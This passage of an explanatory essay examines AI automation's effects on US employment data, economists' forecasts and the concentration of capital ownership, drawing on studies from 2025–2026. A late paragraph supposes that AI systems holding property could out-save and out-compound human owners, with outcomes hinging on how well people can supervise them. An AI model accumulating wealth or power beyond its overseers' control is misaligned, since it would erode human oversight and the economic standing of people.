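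A shortage of demand comes from too much saving, the opposite of the danger in Sachs and Kotlikoff's model, where falling wages leave too little saving to pay for machines. Which problem arises depends on whether owners want to invest more than they save. Early in automation, firms that see weak sales may postpone investment, and then demand falls short unless the central bank or the government steps in. Payments to displaced workers would help most, because those workers would probably spend the money quickly.

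Many models of automated economies cannot show whether weak demand would make unemployment last, because they assume that demand never falls short. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026), for example, keeps output at its potential and lets investment absorb whatever households do not consume.

*Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) examines when the income from machines and artificial labor yields enough saving to pay for further automation. Beyond that point, which the paper calls breakaway, automation can continue without the savings of people who live on wages. Owners could then invest in more machines and sell luxuries to one another. Companies therefore might not keep paying people in order to have customers. Each company would prefer that other companies pay its customers, and in the long run owners as a group could do without most of what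 workers spend.

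## What employment data and forecasts show so far

By December 2026, American employment totals showed nothing like the extreme scenario for 2030. Employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, though analysts had expected them to add about 90,000, but the unemployment rate fell to 4.0%. Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026), which takes its figures from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, puts labor force participation at 61.8% and the share of adults with jobs at 59.3%. Neither has changed much since January.

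According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026), its payroll survey can reliably detect a monthly change only if it is at least about 122,000 jobs. For the household survey, which produces the unemployment rate, the threshold is about 650,000. The loss of 6,000 jobs is therefore indistinguishable from no change, and so is the 178,000 drop in the labor force that Rainey reports for the same month. The drop of 1 million he reports over the past year is harder to dismiss, though retirements and lower immigration would also shrink the labor force.

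If AI were driving many people to give up looking for work, the number of discouraged workers should be rising. It was 448,000 in October, close to its August level of 441,000.

The Budget Lab, a research center at Yale University, regularly checks for a link between AI and jobs. Its October 14 update found no connection between its measures of AI use and employment or unemployment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026). It also found no clear shift in the mix of occupations with AI's arrival. A research review from Brookings, a Washington think tank, found that the mix changed about as fast over the past three years as it did after commercial computers spread from 1984 and the commercial internet from 1996. This is evidence against a sudden disruption, though computers still eliminated a third of accounting clerks' jobs over four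 decades.

### Fewer hires, few layoffs

Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* that the four-week average of new claims for unemployment benefits was 195,000 in November, the lowest on record. Employers laid off only 1% of their workers in September. However, people can normally claim benefits only after losing a job, so the claims figure does not include graduates who were never hired.

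*1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes a November report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, two organizations that study the workforce. The report counts 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than if growth had continued at its 2005–2019 pace. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers attribute the gap to a lack of hiring rather than layoffs, and they warn that higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom may explain part of it. Unlike the 700,000 decline, the 1.5 million estimate depends on treating the old trend as normal.

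In *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI*, Kaymak (2026) of the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland tracked people moving in and out of unemployment. Since late 2022, unemployment has risen more in occupations whose tasks AI is better able to do, especially among young workers. People in these occupations are not losing jobs any faster than others, but they take longer to find new ones, which raises unemployment.

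The *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* (Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues, 2026), which is built from claims for unemployment benefits, provides suggestive evidence that AI-exposed workers with college degrees in California are being laid off at higher rates.

### Young workers in exposed occupations

The most influential study of AI and jobs is *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which three Stanford economists first published in August 2025 and updated a year later. They use records from ADP, which runs payrolls for employers of more than 26 million Americans. They follow the same firms every month from January 2021 to June 2026, covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month. They match job titles to occupations and sort the occupations into five groups by exposure, an estimate of how much of the work AI could do or speed up.

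Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22–25 fell by 11% in the two most exposed groups and rose by 10% in the other three. The shortfall in the exposed occupations is:

1 − (0.89 ÷ 1.10) ≈ 19%

On the same measure, the gap was 15% in July 2025. Older workers show no comparable gap, and employment of people aged 35–49 in the two most exposed groups grew by about 10%.

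This shortfall hardly shows in the total number of jobs. The two exposed groups made up 57% of employment among 22–25-year-olds in 2022, and that age group is less than a tenth of the sample. The shortfall is therefore at most about 1.2% of all jobs in the sample, and the total number of those jobs grew by 6% over the period. Brynjolfsson and his coauthors see no evidence of widespread job losses across the economy.

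The gap comes from hiring. Young workers left or lost their jobs less often than before, and the rate fell at least as much in highly exposed occupations as in others. Base pay has not diverged in the same way, so the adjustment has been in the number of jobs.

One result points to AI more directly. The AI company Anthropic publishes data on which tasks people bring to its model, Claude, and whether they hand the task over or use Claude to help them do it. Employment of young workers fell in jobs where people mostly hand tasks over. In jobs where AI mostly helps, employment was flat or rising, especially for experienced workers. This is the pattern we would expect if AI replaces workers in some jobs and assists them in others, and interest rates would not obviously produce it. However, the usage data cover only Claude users, who may not use AI as employers do.

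The table shows how the estimated gap in employment growth between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations changes when the researchers account for other differences between occupations. It covers workers aged 22–25 at firms that ADP has served since 2018.

| Accounting for | Gap, in percentage points | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | −18 | −25 to −11 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −18 | −26 to −10 |
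| Remote work | −15 | −24 to −6 |
| Share of workers with a college degree | −9 | −19 to +1 |
| All three | −8 | −19 to +3 |

Adjusting for interest rates and remote work makes little difference to the gap, but adjusting for education halves it, and the range then includes zero. Exposed occupations employ more graduates, so it is difficult to separate the effect of AI from anything else that has hurt young graduates since 2022. But AI may be good at the kind of knowledge that people learn from textbooks. If so, AI harms graduates because of their education, and adjusting for education removes part of the real effect.

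The gap is also larger in ADP's records than in national surveys. The ADP sample overrepresents large firms and people in exposed occupations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their results as early indicators, not estimates of what AI has caused.

### Did the decline begin before ChatGPT?

According to Brookings, Iscenko and Millet found in 2026 that job postings had fallen further in occupations more exposed to AI, but that the fall began in 2022, before ChatGPT's release. ChatGPT therefore cannot have started the decline, and they argue that the timing fits the rise in interest rates better than the arrival of AI chatbots. Frank and colleagues found much the same in their paper *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*.

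Job postings reflect employers' hiring plans before employment changes, so they are useful for dating the start of a decline. They are less reliable for measuring its size, because AI can lead firms to advertise jobs they do not intend to fill.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues accept that exposed and less exposed occupations were already on different paths, particularly during the pandemic. They reply that by November 2022 the exposed occupations had returned to roughly their pre-pandemic relative position, so the later fall is more than the reversal of a pandemic boom. The gap kept widening through mid-2026, long after interest rates peaked.

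Both explanations may be partly right. Interest rates are a good explanation for the start of the decline but not for its continuation. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, notes that other researchers have found similar effects on the hiring of young exposed workers in the United States and Britain, starting in 2022. That date doesn't settle the matter, because 2022 includes months before and after ChatGPT's release.

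### Denmark, and what firm comparisons can show

If AI is reducing young workers' employment, firms that use it should cut back on young workers more than firms that do not. Humlum and Vestergaard tested this in Denmark in 2025, as summarized in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026). Employment of young workers in exposed occupations had fallen there too, but the fall was not linked to whether their employers had adopted generative AI. A broader change in demand or in the supply of workers could therefore have caused the decline in both countries.

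This comparison between firms is the strongest evidence against blaming AI, because it tests whether adopting AI reduces employment, not just whether the timing fits. But it can detect only differences between firms. A firm that has not yet adopted AI might stop hiring juniors because it expects to adopt it soon, or because it is losing customers to a competitor that has. Both would reduce employment at firms that count as non-users. Similarly, firms that adopted industrial robots often hired more people while their competitors cut jobs. Firms that adopt AI may also have been growing anyway, and surveys measure adoption poorly. The Danish result also dates from 2025, when AI systems could do far less than they can now.

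### New graduates

Two American studies of recent graduates, both from September 2026, seem to disagree. *Graduating into Disruption*, a Census Bureau working paper, found that employment among new graduates in the subjects most exposed to AI was initially down by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13%. Earnings were lower partly because graduates took jobs in lower-paying industries.

Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, used the government's household survey to measure unemployment among recent graduates in the summer of 2026, when they were looking for work and AI use had become common. Their unemployment rate did not jump compared with earlier summers, and it did not rise significantly relative to older graduates or young people without degrees. Including people who wanted a job but were not counted as unemployed raised the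 rate by nearly two percentage points, but this broader rate also showed no significant increase in 2026.

The two findings are compatible. Fairlie and Wu mainly compare recent graduates as a group, so losses in a few subjects could be too small to show up in a survey of about 60,000 households. Also, a computing graduate who takes a shop job counts as employed, so the loss shows up in earnings and not in the unemployment rate.

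### Why calm totals fit two different futures

Suppose AI has displaced 0.1% of workers after one year, and the total doubles every year. After three years it is 0.4%, or about 650,000 of the 164 million Americans with jobs. That is roughly the smallest change the household survey can detect in a single month, and this one is spread over three years. After seven years the total is 6.4%, or more than 10 million people. If displacement had instead stopped at 0.4%, the employment figures for the first three years would have been the same.

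Steady employment totals are strong evidence that AI had not put several percent of Americans out of work by late 2026. They are much less informative about how quickly AI will affect employment in the future, and the trend in the most affected groups is more useful for that. The employment shortfall among young workers in jobs exposed to AI grew from 15% to 19% in the eleven months to June 2026.

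Job losses from automation can also stay small until a recession. Goldman Sachs economist Joseph Briggs, quoted by Lichtenberg, found that automation displaces few people while the economy is healthy and many more in a downturn. The share of Americans in routine jobs, such as clerks and machine operators, dropped in the recessions of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020 and did not recover. The United States has had no recession since chatbots became common. Spending on AI is also creating jobs for now. Factories added 13,000 workers in November, and Rainey attributes part of the gain to the AI investment boom.

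Brookings warns against believing every company that blames AI for its layoffs. Chief executives may prefer announcing an AI strategy to admitting they hired too many people during the pandemic.

### What forecasters expect

The most detailed forecasts come from a working paper by Karger and colleagues, which the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago published in March 2026. They surveyed academic economists, employees of AI companies, AI policy researchers, superforecasters (forecasters with a proven record of accuracy) and the general public. Respondents gave an overall forecast for the US economy and one for each of three scenarios of what AI could do by 2030, and estimated the probability of each scenario.

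| Scenario | Software | Robots |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | AI handles half of the freelance jobs that take an experienced person a day | Can unload dishwashers in some homes |
| Moderate | AI can do almost all freelance jobs that take five days | Do the dishes as quickly as people |
| Rapid | AI surpasses all freelance software engineers, paralegals and customer service agents | Can help in any home or factory |

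The scenarios count an ability only if AI can perform it as cheaply and reliably as people can. They describe what AI could do, not how widely firms would use it. On average, economists gave a 61.4% probability to moderate or rapid progress and 38.6% to slow progress.

Despite this, their overall forecasts are close to normal. The median respondent in every group expected the economy to grow by 2.5% a year, compared with official and private forecasts of about 2.0% in the medium run and 1.7% in the long run. They expected labor force participation to fall slightly, about as much as population aging alone would cause. Economists cited slow adoption, infrastructure shortages, government responses and the long time that earlier technologies took to change the economy as reasons for these forecasts.

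If AI progress is rapid, economists expect the economy to grow 3.5% a year and labor force participation to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050. They attribute about half of that fall to AI, equivalent to almost 10 million of today's 276 million adults.

The forecasts imply that if machines surpass people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, almost nine-tenths of today's labor force participation rate would remain twenty years later. This is a mild outcome for such a world. In Korinek and Suh's model, wages would collapse. But participation is an incomplete guide to mass unemployment. In the extreme scenario for 2030, for example, unemployment reaches 11.9% although nobody leaves the labor force.

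Forecasters disagree far more about the rapid scenario than about their overall forecasts. Karger and colleagues used the scenario forecasts to find out why forecasters disagree. An overall forecast is an average of the scenario forecasts, weighted by their probabilities, so two people can differ because they expect different AI or because they expect different effects from the same AI. Suppose two economists both expect participation to fall by 7 points if progress is rapid and by 3 points otherwise. If one gives rapid progress a 50% chance and the other 10%, their overall forecasts differ by only 1.6 points. If both instead give it a 30% chance, but one expects rapid progress to lower participation by 2 points and the other by 20, their overall forecasts differ by 5.4 points. The experts' disagreement about the long run was mostly of the second kind, so faster progress in AI would not settle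 it by itself.

Other recent forecasts fall between the extremes. Goldman Sachs expects one more year of little hiring and few layoffs before AI displaces more people. Briggs estimates that AI will eventually displace up to 9% of workers over the whole transition, or about 15 million people today. In *Thoughts on AI’s Impact on the Labor Market, as of October 2026*, Berger (2026) is reasonably confident that AI will not cause unemployment as high as in 2009–2013 for longer than that period lasted. But he expects many workers to make costly job changes and lose pay, and he thinks recessions will remain the main cause of high unemployment.

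### "We Must Act Now"

On July 13, 2026, Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, which also publishes the payroll study, released a four-sentence open letter about AI and the economy. More than 200 economists and AI researchers had signed it, including 16 Nobel laureates, according to ABC News' *Economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact* (2026). The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and some executives at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI also signed.

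The signers wrote that AI may become radically more powerful within ten years and could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster. They saw a risk of large-scale job displacement and an opportunity for large gains in living standards. They called on leaders to build institutions that would steer AI toward complementing people.

The letter gives no probability or date for job losses, so it is consistent with both the Chicago forecasts and the stable employment data. An economist who puts the chance of mass displacement at 10% could sign it, because preparing for an unlikely but serious risk can be worthwhile. The letter is therefore evidence that many leading economists take the possibility seriously, but not that they expect it. The Triple Revolution committee of 1964 went further and wrongly predicted that private employers would create almost no new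 jobs.

### How earlier forecasts have fared

Alarming forecasts about jobs have not come true so far. In May 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. Eighteen months later the unemployment rate was 4.0%. The one-year mark has passed, but his range runs until May 2030. Amodei has since also emphasized that when AI does 90% of a job, people can spend all their time on the other 10%. Larry Fink, head of the investment company BlackRock, worried that 2026 graduates might face their highest unemployment in years, but Fairlie and Wu did not find this.

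Forecasters have, by contrast, underestimated the progress of AI itself. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, several of whose researchers later co-wrote the Chicago paper, held a tournament in which superforecasters and AI experts estimated how likely various advances were. The superforecasters gave AI about a 2% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by 2025. The AI experts gave it about 9%. In July 2025 systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached the gold-medal standard.

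This record suggests that the economists in the Chicago survey may have given too much weight to slow progress, and that a good general forecasting record is no reason to prefer the superforecasters' views on AI. It does not show that their employment forecasts underestimate job losses, because the Olympiad question was about what AI could do, not its effect on jobs. AI has improved faster than these forecasters expected, but employment has held up better than the alarming forecasts implied. AI's abilities have therefore affected employment less, or more slowly, than the alarming forecasts assumed. This could be because firms have been slow to adopt AI or because workers have moved into tasks that it cannot yet do. If slow adoption is the reason, job losses could still follow as firms catch up with the technology.

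## Who would own the automated economy

If machines take over most work, the income that now goes to workers will go to whoever owns the machines. That could be very few people, either because a handful of firms do most of the production or because a handful of people own most of the shares in all firms, even if there are many.

Market concentration and concentrated ownership of wealth can occur separately. Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Capital in the 22nd Century* (December 2025), point out that two companies produce 60–80% of America's carrots. This adds very little to inequality, because carrots bring in a tiny part of national income. In the imaginary country of 1,000 adults, by contrast, ten people could own everything through a hundred fiercely competing firms. Prices would be low, but the 540 people who had lost their pay would still have nothing to spend.

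### Why a few firms might do most of the production

Developing a leading AI model is expensive, while serving one more customer costs little. The largest firms therefore have the lowest costs:

cost per customer = development cost ÷ number of customers + running cost per customer

Suppose a model costs $10 billion a year to develop and $20 a year to run for each customer. A firm with a billion customers breaks even at $30 per customer, and a firm with 100 million breaks even at $120. The larger firm can charge $40 and make a profit of $10 billion, while the smaller one loses money at any price its customers would accept.

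Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from its initial public offering in November 2026 and a private sale alongside it (Zinner 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*). That equals about $22 million for each of its roughly 5,300 employees. Analysts quoted in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO* (Cameron 2026) expect the whole industry to invest $3–4 trillion over the next few years. Few newcomers can raise money on that scale.

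The companies at the top also own parts of one another. Broadcom sells Anthropic computing equipment, offers it loans to help pay for it, and bought about $1 billion of its shares in November. Google, which sells its own AI models, bought about $10 billion of Anthropic's shares. In *Here's who's getting the richest from Anthropic's $81 billion IPO*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) valued Amazon's and Google's combined stakes at $316 billion, about 29% of the company. Counting competing AI firms therefore overstates the number of independent owners.

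If an AI firm had a clear technical lead and its AI could do the work of whole companies, it might earn more by keeping its best model for itself and entering other industries than by selling access. Law firms and drug developers would then face a competitor whose main tool they could not buy. So far the leading AI companies mostly sell access, which lets their customers share the gains.

### What works against it

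Price competition is the main reason to doubt that a few AI firms would take all the income. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of a given level of AI performance falls roughly 13-fold each year, so a lead loses most of its value within a year unless the leader keeps improving.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, limit prices further. The best of them are Chinese and some months behind the leading American models. Suppose an open-weight model can draft a contract for $1, and the leading model's better draft is worth $4 more to the customer. The leading firm can then charge at most $5, so a customer who would have paid $50 without the alternative keeps the other $45.

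Anthropic's accounts are consistent with this picture. Gerry Tsoukalas, co-author of the paper on the layoff trap, told Cameron that the company had only just begun to make an operating profit, on thin margins, and named Chinese rivals as a possible threat to its valuation. Strong competition could explain the thin margins, but so could heavy spending now in order to dominate later.

Anthropic's share price also suggests that investors expected it to become extremely profitable, but not to take over the economy. On November 20 the company was worth around $1.1 trillion. If investors will eventually pay 20 times annual profit for such a company, they were counting on about $55 billion in annual profit, less than 0.2% of US output.

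Earlier technologies also enriched their users more than their makers. Trammell and Patel note that most of the growth from railways went to people who could now ship goods cheaply, and little went to the railways' owners and engineers. In general, the gains go to whoever owns what a new technology needs alongside it. For two centuries those owners were mostly workers, who supplied the labor to run the machines. Under full automation, machines would need land, energy and other machines instead, so any gains that AI firms didn't keep would mostly go to the owners of those resources.

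Competition removes a monopolist's extra profit, but it does not remove all income from capital. A robot that costs $100,000 still has to earn its owner a normal return, or nobody would build it. Cheap AI would help people who already have an income, but it would not provide an income to those without one.

### When capital stops needing labor

The French economist Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that, without strong redistribution, wealth becomes more concentrated from one generation to the next. The rich save a larger share of their income and earn higher returns on their savings. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past but will probably be right about an automated future.

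Their reason is that capital and labor have so far been complements. A worker with two hands gets little use out of a third hammer. When owners add equipment faster than the number of workers grows, each additional piece earns less and wages rise. The effect on income depends on the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor, which measures how strongly firms switch to machines when labor becomes more expensive relative to them:

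capital share ÷ labor share = earlier ratio × (growth factor of capital per worker)^((elasticity − 1) ÷ elasticity)

The table starts from a capital share of 40% and assumes that nothing else changes.

| Elasticity | Capital per worker grows 10-fold | Capital per worker grows 100-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (complements) | 6% | 0.7% |
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 2 (substitutes) | 68% | 87% |

If capital and labor are complements, the rich as a group lose by saving more, because the return on capital falls faster than the amount of capital rises. Their share of income keeps growing if the two are substitutes. The historical evidence favors complements. A review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, cited by Trammell and Patel, found that this result is very robust for the United States. Countries with more capital per worker also tend to have smaller capital shares. The capital share in rich countries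 has stayed between about 20% and 40% because technology kept raising the amount of equipment each worker could use.

Full automation would remove the shortage of hands. Robots could operate and build other robots, so the thousandth would be nearly as useful as the first, and the elasticity would be above one. Trammell and Patel conclude that the capital share would approach 100%, and that income would then follow wealth. (Poor countries would suffer too, since underused labor is what lets them catch up.)

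The effect on inequality is easy to estimate. Suppose the wealthiest tenth of households earn 30% of all wages and own 87% of all capital, which is their share of US stocks:

top tenth's share of income = labor share × 30% + capital share × 87%

When the labor share is 60%, they receive 53% of national income. If it falls to 3%, as in the imaginary country after automation, they receive 85%, even though nobody has bought or sold any shares.

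### How unequal ownership is today

Trammell and Patel put the Gini coefficient in the United States at 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth, and over 0.9 for publicly traded shares. A coefficient of 0 means that everyone has the same amount, and 1 means that one person has everything.

The income figure is lower than the official one. The Census Bureau's *Income in the United States* counts money income before tax and leaves out benefits in kind, and its Gini coefficient has been close to 0.49 in recent years. The wealth figure is probably low as well, since estimates based on the Federal Reserve's household survey have generally been above 0.8. Trammell and Patel first printed 0.83, from a UBS report, and replaced it in January 2026 after the report went offline.

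According to the Federal Reserve's *Share of Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares*, households between the 50th and 90th percentiles of wealth held 11.6% of household-owned shares in early 2026, down from a peak of 21.2% in 2002. The bottom half held 1.1%, which leaves about 87% for the top tenth. In the autumn of 2025, the top 1% held $28.3 trillion, according to the Federal Reserve's *Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares Held by the Top 1%*, and the 90th to 99th percentiles held $20.9 trillion. The top 1% therefore held about half of all household-owned shares, and the top 0.1%, some 130,000 households, held nearly a quarter.

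Trammell and Patel calculated their figure of 0.9 by treating households within each of four wealth groups as equal. The same method gives 0.87 with the newer official numbers, mainly because the Federal Reserve assigns the 50th to 90th percentiles about twice the share that Trammell and Patel used. The method understates the true figure because holdings within each group are also unequal, so about 0.9 is plausible. However, the official category leaves out shares held in workplace pension plans, which matter more to middle-class households than to the very rich.

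In 2025, 19.0% of families owned shares directly, and their typical holding was $30,000 (Beren, 2026, *Fewer Families Own Stocks Directly*). At a 5% return, that would bring in $1,500 a year. As of 2022, 42% of Americans held no stock, even through a fund.

Poorer people also own assets that are badly suited to an automated economy. The poorest half of Americans hold about half of their wealth in real estate, usually their own home. Trammell and Patel argue that a cheap house contributes nothing to making computers, robots or energy, and that most of its value comes from the building or from being close to other people. If all wealth gained equally from automation, the income Gini coefficient would rise to about 0.75. They expect a figure closer to 0.95 because shares would gain more than houses. The highest recorded for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

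### Fortunes that grow at different speeds

The increase to 0.95 does not require the rich to do anything unusual. If some owners also save more or earn higher returns than others, the gap keeps widening:

gap after t years = starting gap × ((1 + faster growth rate) ÷ (1 + slower growth rate))^t

If two equal fortunes grow by 6% and 4% a year, the first will be 2.6 times as large as the second after 50 years and 6.7 times as large after 100. The difference in growth could come from better investments or from lower spending, since two families might both earn 6% while one of them spends a third of it. If automation raised the growth rates to 30% and 20%, the first fortune would be 2.6 times as large as the second after 12 years.

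Large investors seem to earn higher returns than small ones. Piketty found that the biggest American university endowments outperformed smaller ones between 1980 and 2010, probably because they could hire better managers and choose from more investments. Trammell and Patel add that much of the economy's growth comes from young private companies, which ordinary savers cannot invest in. The share of US corporate capital in private companies has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%. Trammell and Patel attribute this rise to the growing importance of secret technology, which outside investors in a public market cannot easily value.

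Two things have broken up fortunes in the past. One is division among heirs. If a family has two children in every generation, each heir's share halves about every 30 years, which reduces growth of 6% a year to about 3.6% per heir. The other is newcomers, such as founders who start with little and overtake the old rich. Trammell and Patel expect newcomers to disappear once the best entrepreneurs are AI systems that somebody already owns. Young people could no longer save from wages, so their wealth would depend on what they inherited from their parents. The wealth gap between young and old is already widening. ABC News' *Americans 75 and older are wealthiest age group, Fed survey finds* (2026) reports that the youngest families' wealth fell over the past three years while share prices raised that of the oldest.

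However, differences in returns matter less to most people than they seem to. The average household in the top 1% owns about 2,300 times as much stock as the average household in the bottom half. Multiplying that ratio by 6.7 over a century would change little for people who start with almost nothing. Differences in returns would have a much larger effect on which of the rich ended up owning most of the economy.

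Trammell and Patel acknowledge that AI might also narrow the difference in returns by making secret technology easier to value and small savings easier to pool. If everyone earned the same return and saved at the same rate, inequality would stop growing, but only after the rise in the capital share had pushed it to a very high level.

### Anthropic goes public

Trammell and Patel wrote that the sultan of Oman could invest directly in xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, but an American's retirement account could not. That changed about six months later, in June 2026, when SpaceX, which had taken over xAI, sold shares to the public and raised a record $75 billion. Anthropic broke the record on November 19 by raising $81.3 billion, and Randall (2026), in *Anthropic IPO opens retail access to AI at scale*, presented the sale as individual investors' first chance to buy into the most advanced AI. Both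 companies seem to have decided they needed more money than private investors would supply. Trammell and Patel expected companies to stop going public only when a few people owned almost everything, so the listings do not contradict that prediction.

The listings also came late. In March 2025 investors valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion. At the offer price of $83 a share it was worth about $1.1 trillion, so nearly all of the increase in its value came before the public could buy shares, though part of that increase was money later investors had put in. Sound Ventures, an investment firm co-founded by the actor Ashton Kutcher, turned $435 million into about $7 billion. For buyers at the offer price to get the same return, Anthropic would have to be worth about $17 trillion.

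Before the listing, ordinary savers with index funds owned a little of Anthropic through Amazon and Google, which are public companies and hold stakes in it. But access does little for people who have no money to invest. If Americans held all of Anthropic in the same proportions as other shares, the bottom half would own 1.1% of it, or about $180 per household.

The listing also shows that newcomers can still become extremely rich. Five years after starting the company, each of the seven founders held shares worth about $20 billion. Cameron reports an estimate that up to 2,800 employees had holdings worth more than $10 million. These people got their shares largely by working, a route that full automation would close.

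Voting power in a company can differ from ownership. Anthropic's founders own about 13% of the company but control 50.1% of the votes. Thoelcke (2026), in *What You'll Actually Own If You Buy Into the Anthropic IPO*, warned buyers that their votes were capped and that a trust would choose the board. The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, which would be worth over $110 billion, but the pledge is not legally binding. Trammell and Patel expect foundations to own a growing part of an automated economy. American law requires foundations to spend only 5% of their assets a year, and their investments could grow much faster than that.

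### Would the capital share reach 100%?

The economist Brian Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, accepts that easier substitution would raise the capital share but doubts that it would approach 100%. For that to happen, he argues, owners would have to go on adding capital forever, and they will do so only if the next machine always earns enough:

required return = depreciation + the return savers need in order to wait

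AI hardware loses value quickly because better hardware keeps replacing it. If it loses 30% of its value a year and savers require a 3% annual return, each new machine has to earn 33% of its price every year, however many machines already exist. Owners stop adding machines once returns drop below that, and capital's share of income might settle at 60%, 70% or 80%.

This objection is weaker than it looks, because most of the 30% is obsolescence. A $100 machine has to earn $33 in its first year. But if it loses value because an equally good one costs $70 a year later, the new one has to earn only $23. If progress eventually stopped, obsolescence would stop too, and with the 5% that Albrecht suggests for physical wear, the required return would be 8%. Scarce land or energy could still eventually push returns below that.

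If capital's share of income stopped rising at 70%, Trammell and Patel's prediction that labor's share falls to nothing would be wrong, but this would weaken their conclusion about inequality much less. In the example above, the top tenth would receive 70% of national income, compared with 53% today and 85% after almost complete automation.

Albrecht also argues that labor would become worthless only if people had no comparative advantage in anything. But people can still earn a wage while labor's share of income shrinks toward zero, as in Restrepo's model. A stronger reason to doubt Trammell and Patel's argument is that people might keep paying for human services, since the argument depends on customers finding machine-made alternatives close enough.

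### Whether the owners would stay owners

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, thinks that Trammell and Patel's conclusion follows easily from their premises but that the premises are unlikely to hold. He lists assumptions they leave unstated, including that people remain the main owners of capital, that people can still make sensible investment decisions when AI is far more capable than they are, and that the law continues to protect property at any scale.

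Trammell and Patel's own reasoning counts against the first of these. They argue that the future belongs to those who save the most and invest with the longest horizon. An AI system that could own property and spent nothing on itself would do both better than any human family. If the law let AI systems hold assets, compounding would favor them over even the most patient heirs. If it did not, the outcome would depend on how well people could supervise the systems that managed their money.

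Property rights could also fail. A democratic government facing extreme inequality might tax or confiscate large fortunes, and Mowshowitz expects that it would. A small group in control of the most capable AI might instead take what others own. Neither possibility makes it safer to have no assets, but both make forecasts of who will own what in a hundred years very unreliable. The argument is stronger for the first few decades of automation, when today's shareholders and laws would probably still be in place.

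Mowshowitz also questions whether unequal wealth is a problem in itself. He would gladly accept a thousand times his present wealth in a world where other people owned galaxies. The economist Tom Holden, whom he quotes, thinks that only inequality in consumption matters, because an owner who reinvests everything leaves no one else with less to consume. Trammell and Patel reply that ownership also brings power, and Mowshowitz agrees that this is a good reason to worry about unequal wealth.

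A decent minimum income for everyone would be cheap in a rich enough economy. If the imaginary country's income grew from $100 million to $1 billion, paying each of its 1,000 adults $50,000 a year would cost 5% of the new total. The owners could easily afford this, but people without work or shares would need some way to make them pay.

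## Whether people without work could claim a share of output

People with neither a job nor shares can live only on what a relative, a charity, an owner or the state gives them. For two centuries most people have not had to rely on generosity alone, because employers and governments needed their work.

### What work gives people besides pay

Workers can hurt an employer by going on strike. In the imaginary country before automation, a one-week strike by all 600 workers would halt production and cost the owners about $385,000 in income. After automation, 540 of them have no jobs, so they cannot strike. The 60 who still have jobs might be able to stop the machines, but they would probably bargain only for themselves.

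According to *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), governments also need citizens to pay taxes, to serve as the soldiers and police who keep them in power, and to write, interpret and enforce laws. A government that relies on taxes from its citizens' work has a reason to educate them, and one that recruits its soldiers from the population cannot treat that population too badly, because soldiers can refuse orders.

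Automation can make a government richer and still weaken this link. If the imaginary country taxes all income at 20%, it collects $10 million before automation, $6 million of it from wages. Afterwards it collects $20 million, $600,000 of it from wages. Its revenue doubles, but the skills and health of most citizens now hardly affect it.

### Why elites have shared power

In early nineteenth-century Britain a small elite controlled Parliament, yet over the following decades it gave the vote to people who were likely to tax it. *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) explains this as a way to avoid revolution. In its model, a rich minority governs and a poor majority can overthrow it, but only in occasional periods of unrest. The rich can calm the unrest by handing out money, but they have no reason to keep paying once it ends, so the poor have little reason to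 trust a promise of future payments. Extending the vote makes that promise credible because the poor majority then sets the taxes.

Suppose average income is $100, with the poorest 90% earning $30 each and the richest 10% earning $730. Taxes can go no higher than 40%, because people would otherwise move their capital into production at home, which the state cannot tax. If the state shares the revenue equally, each poor person ends up with $58, a gain of $28. A revolution destroys 55% of the country's capital and divides the rest among the poor, which gives them $50 a year each. If the poor value next year's income at 95% of this year's, then:

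yearly value of transfers paid only during unrest = $58 − 0.95 × chance of a calm year × $28

| What the poor can expect | Worth per year |
|---|---|
| Nothing changes | $30 |
| Transfers during unrest, which comes in half of all years | $44.70 |
| Revolution | $50 |
| Transfers during unrest, which comes in four years out of five | $52.70 |
| The vote, and transfers every year | $58 |

When unrest is rare, temporary transfers are worth less to the poor than a revolution, so the rich have to extend the vote. When unrest occurs in more than about 70% of years, transfers are enough, and the rich can keep power.

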